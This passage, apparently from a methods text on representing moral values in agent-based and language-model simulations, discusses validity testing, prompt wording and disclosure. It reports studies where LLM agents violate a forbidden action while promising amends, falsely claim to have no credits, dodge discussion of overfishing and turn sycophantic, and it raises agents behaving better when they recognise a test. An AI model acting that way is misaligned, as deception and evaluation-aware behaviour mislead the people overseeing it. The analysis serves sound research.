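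The paper's "54%" reduction in violations is a fall of 54 percentage points, from 69% of Gemini's turns to about 15%, so the relative reduction is larger than 54%. The rise of "over 1000%" in cooperative behaviour is much less impressive. Under scarcity, Gemini's score rose from 0.2 to 10.94, but the number of messages and invitations accounts for 10.90 of the final score. Actual transfers of power rose from zero to 2.3 per run, but they contribute only 0.04 because the score counts them as a rate per turn.

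Judging by the logs, telling agents about guilt after they act seems to have one advantage. Agents that read about guilt in advance sometimes planned around it, taking power now and intending to make amends later. Mohammadi and Yavari call this "transactional morality". With the variables, agents read the sentence about guilt only after they had acted. One agent then tried to make amends by giving power to the others, although nobody had told it to do so and its location did not allow transfers.

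### Fairness as something agents discuss

Prompts can also give agents different ideas of fairness and leave them to argue. *Learning to Be Fair* (2026) treats fairness as subjective and negotiable in two scenarios where agents divide resources. Agents with different roles, relationships and moral commitments reflect on a division, give one another feedback in words and may reach a shared norm. The framework uses standard measures of allocation and also considers how the agents made the decision and how satisfied they are with it.

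This lets a modeller study parts of fairness that the village's variables miss. If the villagers could talk, the modeller could record whether the council heard Y1's objection before assigning guard duty, whether it gave a reason and whether Y1 accepted it.

But agreement among the agents is weak evidence that a division is fair. If one language model controls all the villagers, they may agree because they share the same training. Y1 might also accept the danger because language models tend to be agreeable. In the communities of Zhang and colleagues, the benevolence prompts went together with more sycophancy, or excessive flattery and deference. A modeller should therefore report who bears the risk as well as who consented to it.

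### Weighing words against formulas

The best reason to use words is that a language model can respond to circumstances the modeller wrote no variable for. Suppose Y2 explains that a storm destroyed the family's food and asks for three extra fish. A fisher rewarded for equal catches would have to refuse, because the reward has no term for storms. A language-model fisher can weigh the explanation, ask the neighbours whether it is true, and agree to help this once. The modeller can also revise the value by editing a sentence, whereas agents that learn from rewards have to train again.

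That flexibility makes the exact wording important, and a prompt often contains more than its label suggests. Zhang and colleagues' prompt for rejecting power also includes support for equality, fairness and mutual respect. Their prompt for rejecting benevolence includes an instruction to focus on one's own advantage, and their prompt for rejecting tradition includes praise for innovation. Using these prompts therefore compares one value with another, not with its absence. Mohammadi and Yavari list use of the forbidden grid under "Allowed Actions" in their prompt and give survival as the agent's primary goal. An agent that uses the grid might be resolving a contradiction in its instructions, not ignoring a moral rule it understood.

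Zhou and colleagues tested other wordings of the prompts. A second language model inferred each agent's moral type from its behaviour and was right 89% of the time with the original prompts, and 87% and 86% of the time with two rewrites. Removing the agents' memory had a larger effect, reducing accuracy to 78%. These results suggest that agents still act in character when the prompts are reworded. But the study's main result was which moral types survived, and the tests don't establish that the same types would survive under the rewritten prompts.

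Another difficulty is that a language model has values from its training before the modeller writes a prompt. In the questionnaire above, GPT-4o already scores 5.5 out of 6 for benevolence. The prompt to embrace benevolence raises this only to 5.9, while the prompt to reject it lowers the score to 1.2. The second prompt is therefore a far larger intervention, even though it is worded as the opposite of the first. A modeller should not treat a village of GPT-4o fishers with no value prompt as a neutral baseline, because the fishers already report high benevolence.

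Those trained values are also hard to establish, because different questionnaires can give conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues used two. On the first, which runs from 1 to 6, the Mistral model scored 5.0 for benevolence and 3.6 for power. On the second, which runs from 0 to 10, it scored 5.1 for benevolence and 8.8 for power.

Changing one value may not change the others as it would in people. In Schwartz's theory, values form a circle in which neighbours tend to go together and opposites conflict, so someone who cares more about power should care less about universalism. Zhang and colleagues checked how often the prompts moved related values in the direction the theory predicts. The score was between 0.47 and 0.51, about what it would be if those values had moved up or down at random, though they call it high. The prompts reliably changed the value they named, but there is little sign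 that other values changed with it as they would in people.

An agent may also recognise a test. An action called "TAP_FORBIDDEN", with a warning about hospitals, looks very much like an ethics exam, and a language model that treats it as one may behave better than it would elsewhere. If the model treats it as a game instead, it may disregard the harm because the patients are imaginary. A modeller cannot tell from the number of violations which explanation is right, but can at least rename the action, describe the same harm in ordinary language and see whether the number changes.

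Finally, agents' actions can differ from their words. Even when its prompt described guilt, Qwen used the grid 20.8 times per run under scarcity, often while promising to make up for it. In Emergence World, agents with credits claimed to have none. In GovSim, agents that had taken too many fish tended to avoid the subject. A modeller who judged these societies by the agents' stated values would overestimate how well they behaved.

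Words therefore seem most suitable for motives, where a range of reasonable interpretations is acceptable and may even be the point of the simulation. They are a poor way to impose a strict limit, because the language model may not follow even a clear prohibition. If no villager may sail in a storm, the program should remove the option. To study whether villagers would obey such a rule, the program should keep the option and count every departure from the harbour, whatever the fishers say about safety.

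## Testing whether the encoding does what it claims

A count of departures from the harbour shows whether the fishers obey a rule about storms, but not whether the rule keeps anyone alive. A program can be free of bugs and still measure the wrong thing, so the modeller has to test the encoding of a value as well as the code. These steps run roughly from cheap to expensive:

| Step | Sign of failure |
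|---|---|
| 1. Compare the measure with the conception it stands for | A run that the conception condemns gets a good score |
| 2. Score the same runs with rival measures | The policies change places |
| 3. Keep one measure of the value out of the agents' rewards | The rewarded measure improves and the other does not |
| 4. Vary the weights, horizon, thresholds and seeds | A small, arbitrary change reverses the conclusion |
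| 5. Search for behaviour that raises the score but defeats the value | The search finds some |
| 6. Ask affected people to judge sample runs | They prefer low-scoring runs and can say why |

If step 2 or 4 fails, the measure may still be right, and the modeller may only need to state a narrower conclusion.

### Whether the measure fits the conception

Social scientists use the term construct validity for the fit between a measure and the idea it is meant to capture. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the concept to computer systems. One of its examples is software that American health services use to find the patients who would gain most from extra care. The software estimates patients' needs from the cost of their care. Much less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, because Black patients had less access to care. In one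 such system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. The simulations in earlier sections supply a failure for each:

| Aspect | Question | Failure in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Villagers who rest for five seasons and then empty the sea score higher for sustainability than villagers who keep it full |
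| Content validity | Does the measure cover what the conception includes, and nothing else? | The rules for a "sustainable" power grid have no variable for the source of the energy |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | The apple game's sustainability measure rates all three fishing policies equal after ten seasons, although they leave 50, 70 and 100 fish |
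| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid measuring something else? | A "cooperation" score rises to 10.94, of which messages and invitations make up 10.90 |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts outside its formula? | A town with almost no crime looks safe, but all its agents die |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded beliefs about the value? | Hunger shortens lives, but the village's expected deaths are lowest when everyone is hungry |
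| Consequential validity | What happens when someone acts on it? | An algorithm that maximises the lowest well-being among survivors lets the worst-off agent die |

Validity is a matter of degree, so a measure can do well on some aspects and badly on others. Jacobs and Wallach also warn that agreement between two untested measures proves little, since both may have the same flaw. For example, two measures of inequality that leave out dead agents will agree, but neither will reflect any deaths. A measure of discrimination fails this step if it stays at zero even when swapping two agents' labels changes what they catch.

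A measure also has to be reliable, which means that similar inputs produce similar scores. Jacobs and Wallach mention a teacher whose score, based on pupils' test results, went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. The number of drownings in one run of the village is also unreliable. Nobody drowns in 64% of runs under open access and 85% under the low equal quota. A modeller who compared a single run of each would see a tie 59% of the time and the wrong order about 10% of the time.

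### Rival measures and a measure held back

Scoring saved runs again with another formula takes almost no extra work. In the village, the low equal quota ranks first, family quotas second and open access last, whether the modeller measures the fish left after ten seasons, the number of seasons with at least 50 fish, or the season in which the stock runs out. The modeller can therefore say that the low equal quota protects the stock best without having to choose between these measures.

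For the protection of life, by contrast, the order of every pair of policies depends on whether the measure is expected deaths, the highest individual risk or expected seasons of life lost. The claim that the low equal quota is the safest policy is therefore too strong, and the modeller should say which kind of danger the quota reduces.

When rankings change, the modeller should find out whether the formulas measure the same conception in different ways or represent different conceptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about fairness formulas are really disputes about values, and that stating them mathematically hides this from the people affected. Whether to count deaths or lost seasons is also a dispute about values, so a better formula will not settle it.

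Step 3 needs a measure that can change independently of the reward. Suppose the villagers learn from a reward for raising the lowest total catch over ten seasons. They could each reach 15 fish, the amount they need, by catching them all in the first season and none in the other nine. If fish don't keep, each villager goes hungry for nine seasons. A count of hungry seasons would detect this, but the Gini index of total catches would not, because everyone's total is the same.

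The modeller also has to avoid using the second measure to choose which results to publish. Someone who trains twenty versions of the villagers and publishes the one with the fewest hungry seasons has optimised for that measure too, and needs a different measure for the test.

### Varying the settings

Changing one setting at a time can miss a reversal in how the quotas rank. The low equal quota gives the largest total catch over 60 seasons without discounting, and also over an endless run with a discount factor of 0.99. But over 60 seasons with a discount factor of 0.99, family quotas give the largest total, 219.3 compared with 217.4 for the low equal quota.

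Reporting the value at which the result changes, such as the weight of 0.375 on the lowest catch in the earlier weighted sum, is more useful than calling the result "robust". Readers can then decide whether their own value would be above or below it. The modeller should also add and remove policies to check for rank reversal.

The number of seeds matters most when policies have similar expected results. Expected deaths are 0.20 under family quotas and 0.15 under the low equal quota. If accidents are independent, a modeller who runs each policy 100 times will rank them in the wrong order about one time in six. With 1,000 runs of each, that happens about one time in 400.

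*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the same seeds for the conditions it compares, which reduces the noise in the differences. It also limits its claims to the direction of each effect and the ranking of the conditions. This is sensible for moral measures, because their exact values seldom mean much.

### Searching for behaviour that defeats the value

The modeller can look for loopholes directly by training agents on the measure alone and watching the highest-scoring runs. The modeller can also write bad policies by hand and score them. For example, a policy that lowers the minimum once and then raises it in tiny steps would have exposed the weakness of rewards that depend only on whether the minimum rose or fell.

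One of the village's own measures fails this test. The earlier conception of sustainability as a living for the present villagers counts how many people catch at least 15 fish in ten seasons. Under the low equal quota, 48 fish go to four people:

| Division of 48 fish | People with enough | Total shortfall | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 0 | 12 | 36 |
| 15, 15, 15, 3 | 3 | 12 | 144 |

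A planner that learned to maximise the number of people with enough would choose the second division and nearly starve one villager, even though the measure was meant to represent the norm that nobody should have less than they need. Adding up the shortfalls doesn't help, because the totals are equal. Squaring each shortfall before adding makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones with the same total. Economists have measured poverty this way since James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed the method in 1984.

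When the agents are language models, researchers also need to search the prompts. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* checks that its prompts contain no terms such as "gaming" or "Goodhart", which could reveal to the agents what the researchers are looking for. It also applies an existing checklist for such simulations, which covers prompts that give agents the goal under study and agents that agree too easily because they share one model.

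A search that finds nothing is weak evidence if the agents were poor learners or had few possible actions.

### Asking the people affected

The modeller can show people pairs of runs without the scores and ask which run is fairer, or which they would rather live in. Pairs on which rival measures disagree are the most informative. People should see the history of each run and not just a summary, since a villager may object to how the council chose the guard even if the catches look fine. A measure unrelated to fairness would still agree with people about half the time, so 60% agreement over a few pairs is very weak evidence that the measure captures fairness.

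The villagers' reasons matter more than the percentage. If they consistently reject a high-scoring run because one person bears all the danger, they have identified something the measure lacks, but rejecting it because they dislike the Y family doesn't reveal a gap in the measure.

A language model can judge thousands of runs, but it is then a measure itself and needs the same tests. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine language models as judges. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), a study of values in discussions between language-model agents, the judge agreed only moderately with human annotators.

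### Comparing agents with human players

Recorded human behaviour is easier to obtain than considered judgements, but it shows what people do rather than what they think is right on reflection. In the ultimatum game, one player demands part of a sum (here 1,000) and the other accepts or refuses. Mercuur and colleagues compared their value-based agents with three other kinds, using 5,950 demands and replies from people who played the game.

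The norm-based agents do what they think others expect. A responder treats the average demand it has seen as the most anyone should ask. A proposer aims halfway between the lowest demand it has seen refused and the highest it has seen accepted. In a fourth model, some agents follow values and the others follow norms.

| Players | First-round demand | First-round acceptance | Over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
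| Humans | 562 (95% interval 547–576) | 81% (76–85%) | Demands rise slightly, and acceptance dips and recovers |
| Selfish learners | 551 | 60% | Match neither average, but show some similar ups and downs |
| Value-based | 561 | 82% | Never change |
| Norm-based | 494 | 50% | Match demands but not acceptance |
| Mixture | Matches if norm-followers are few | Matches if norm-followers are few | Matches both averages in most rounds, but misses the late rise in acceptance |

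The mixture did best overall, but the first-round data cannot distinguish it from agents that follow only values. The number of norm-followers is another setting the modellers could adjust. Mercuur and colleagues suggest taking such settings from separate evidence about people's values, which would make a match with the data more convincing.

The selfish learners' average demand falls inside the human interval even though they give no weight to fairness. A modeller who looked only at demands could therefore explain the same behaviour by fairness or by greed. Since a match with human demands doesn't identify the motive, it can't show that the motive is good.

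The norm-based agents are an especially clear example of the gap between what is common and what is right. A responder that has seen demands of 800, 850 and 900 will accept 850, the average, and keep only 150. In a society of greedy proposers, this model might predict behaviour accurately, but its agents would treat greed as what people *should* do. The value-based model also makes a moral assumption, because it scores a refusal, which leaves both players with nothing, as perfectly fair. Even if the data support this as a description of human psychology, someone who thinks waste is unfair has no reason to accept it as an ethical claim.

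### Scoring a device for people with dementia

Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Assisted Ethics*, propose using simulations to test designs that would be risky or impractical to try out with vulnerable people. In their method, ethical compliance quantification, the modeller lists the values, decides which events in a run matter to each, and writes formulas that turn those events into scores.

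In a simple example, Schicktanz and colleagues score a care home's floor plan for efficiency by dividing the straight-line distance to a destination by the distance someone walks. If two residents must each get to a room 20 metres away, and one walks 25 metres and the other 50, their scores are 0.8 and 0.4. Fairness is the lower score divided by the higher, which here is 0.5, where 1 is best. They point out that people might reasonably want a correction for how fit each resident is.

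Their main simulation concerns a smart watch for residents who lose their way. The watch detects disorientation, prompts the wearer and, after a set number of failed prompts, calls a nurse. The method has two feedback loops:

- **Policy feedback.** The designer changes the device's rules, such as how many prompts must fail, and compares the scores.
- **Feedback on the measure.** The designer looks at how a formula ranks the rules and revises the formula if the ranking makes no sense.

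The second loop proved necessary in the simulation by Schicktanz and colleagues, which first measured danger as the share of time a resident was disoriented. Over 1,809 runs, this measure made calling a nurse at once look less safe than waiting for five failed prompts, because it counted residents as unsafe even while a nurse was guiding them. When the researchers counted only disoriented time without a nurse, calling at once came out safer, as it should.

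With the new formula, residents were safer with the watch than when nurses worked without it, but the watch also increased the nurses' workload. When it waited longer before calling a nurse, nurses had more time for other care, but residents stayed lost for longer. The researchers call the score for that extra time "fairness", but it measures how much extra time staff have, not who receives it, so a home that gave all of it to one resident would score just as well.

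The scores also omit people's differing wishes about alerts. The researchers learned from their interviews that some people with dementia wanted directions but did not want the device to alert anyone else, while others accepted alerts to relieve their carers. Calling a nurse at once is the safest rule, but it goes against the first group's wishes.

Revising a formula until its ranking looks right is also risky, because if the designer always sides with intuition, the scores can never correct a mistaken one. The change to the safety formula is convincing because it has a reason independent of the ranking, which is that a resident with a nurse is not wandering alone. Testing the revised formula on new situations would be even better.

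Schicktanz and colleagues took the chance of a wrong turn from a study of eight people with dementia, and say that their model is too simple to guide the design of a real watch. A model must be more realistic to find the best rule for the watch than to find flaws in a formula. The simulated residents' values also stay fixed, while real people's preferences change as dementia progresses. Schicktanz and colleagues want people to make the final judgement. They recommend showing people simulated results before asking what they prefer, since few can picture what "three prompts before calling a nurse" would be like.

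### What an added sentence can show

In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) carefully test whether a motive has its supposed effect when agents run on language models. They add one sentence to every agent's profile and compare the result with a run with the same model, profiles and starting conditions but without the sentence. They record their prediction beforehand, repeat the comparison with different models and wordings, and read the logs to see how the effect came about.

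In one of their four simulations, four agents decide how much to pay into a shared fund and can spend credits to punish one another. Without an added sentence, agents contribute in 84.8% of their decisions and punish 6.7 times per run. The sentences changed this as follows:

| Motive in the sentence | Share of decisions to contribute (percentage points) | Punishments per run | Average contribution (credits) |
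|---|---|---|---|
| Matching what others are likely to give | +12.0 | −3.6 | +0.98 |
| Dislike of ending up with less than others | +0.4 | +4.6 | +1.26 |
| Willingness to pay to make a point | −2.7 | +15.6 | +1.45 |
| Maximising one's own credits | −78.6 | −4.9 | −7.61 |

The third sentence made agents punish far more, as intended. They also contributed larger amounts, but slightly less often, so whether it "increased cooperation" depends on whether the modeller measured the size or the frequency of contributions.

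The second sentence expresses a version of envy, and its effect depended heavily on wording and position. Half of its 26 wordings raised the share of contributors and half lowered it. Moving the sentence from the end of the profile to near the beginning lowered its estimated effect by 10.9 points. A modeller who tried only one wording in one position could have reported that a dislike of inequality either helps or harms cooperation. By contrast, every wording about maximising credits sharply reduced contributions.

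A change in the outcome also does not confirm the explanation for it. In another simulation, a sentence about copying the people around you raised contributions by 1.76 credits, but the rise was already there in the first period, before any agent had seen what others gave. Copying cannot have caused that initial rise. Testing for copying would require changing what agents see.

This kind of experiment can show that a sentence changes an outcome in a particular simulated world, and how far the result holds across models and wordings, but not that real people with the same motive would behave the same way. Liu and colleagues say that it does not replace comparison with human data. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) adds that a language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, so the claim that an agent represents a certain kind of person needs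 its own justification. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* found that agents' main problem was failing to express their assigned values from the start, and that plausible conversation could hide this.

### Who answers for the moral choices

Some modellers would say these choices are not really moral, because a simulation only explores consequences. In Schelling's model, for example, the colours separate at a threshold of 30%, whether or not anyone approves of separation. Schicktanz and colleagues make a related point when they call their method "value agnostic", meaning it can process any value for which someone supplies a formula.

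David (2021), in *Ethics and Agent-Based Computational Social Models*, argues that implementing a social simulation involves moral judgement. He borrows a test from earlier work on algorithms, under which a program contains an essential value judgement if designers with the same purpose but different values would have rational reasons to write it differently. In Schelling's model, for example, someone has to decide which threshold makes an agent "tolerant". The facts don't determine whether a household that wants 30% similar neighbours is tolerant, so David regards choosing the threshold as taking a moral stand. He adds that users with different values can reasonably interpret the same program differently.

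The test gives sensible results in the village. Designers who disagree about ethics have no moral reason to disagree about whether fish regrow before or after the catch, but they may well disagree about whether to count hunger by person or by household, because counting by household assumes that families share.

Each "if–then" result may be neutral, but the decision about which results to compute is not. A defender of the neutral view could remove the judgement from David's example by reporting the threshold as 30% and never using the word "tolerant". Changing the label doesn't change what the model includes, though. A village model without drowning can give accurate results about fish and still leave out the consequence that matters most to Y1. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), on testing the values of language models, goes further and holds that "every validity claim is simultaneously a value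 claim".

The people who build a model are not the only ones who make such choices. Perello-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues, in *On three ethical aspects involved in using agent-based social simulation for policy-making*, distinguish three levels:

- **Building the model.** The modeller chooses the relevant values, the indicators that stand for them and the way agents make decisions. In their water example, one indicator of social justice is the share of households that use less than 100 litres per person per day.
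- **Validating it.** The designers check that the model supports responsible use. They should ask whether it considers everyone affected, whether others can audit it, and whether its results would stand up in a public hearing.
- **Using it.** Policy-makers have to understand the model's limits and effects, and know whether they are using it to learn, to predict or to persuade.

Perello-Moragues and colleagues worry that policy-makers may treat a model as a black box and, in the worst case, give up their responsibility. Writing about their communities of language-model agents, Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that generalising too far from a stylised environment could lead to invalid claims about policy or safety.

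This division of responsibility seems right. A modeller cannot answer for everything a council does with a simulation, but the council can only answer for choices it is able to see. David therefore wants social simulations to be open source, though he accepts that the people affected would need better digital skills to examine them. Most villagers will never read the code, so the modeller should also explain the moral choices in ordinary language.

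### What to disclose about each moral variable

A published model should state the following for every variable that stands for a moral value:

- **Conception:** what the moral word means here, who chose that meaning, and which serious rival they rejected.
- **Formula:** what it counts, for whom, over what period and in what unit, including how it treats agents that die.
- **Role:** whether it is an outcome measure, a motive, a rule or part of an institution, and whether agents receive rewards based on it.
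- **Settings:** the weights, thresholds, horizon, discount factor and number of seeds, with the points at which the conclusion changes.
- **Wording:** for language-model agents, the model, the full prompts and the results of other wordings.
- **Tests:** the rival measures, the loopholes found, and the judgements of affected people, including those who disagreed.
- **Omissions:** the parts of the value that the model has no variable for.
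- **Materials:** the code and the saved histories of the runs, so that others can apply a different measure.
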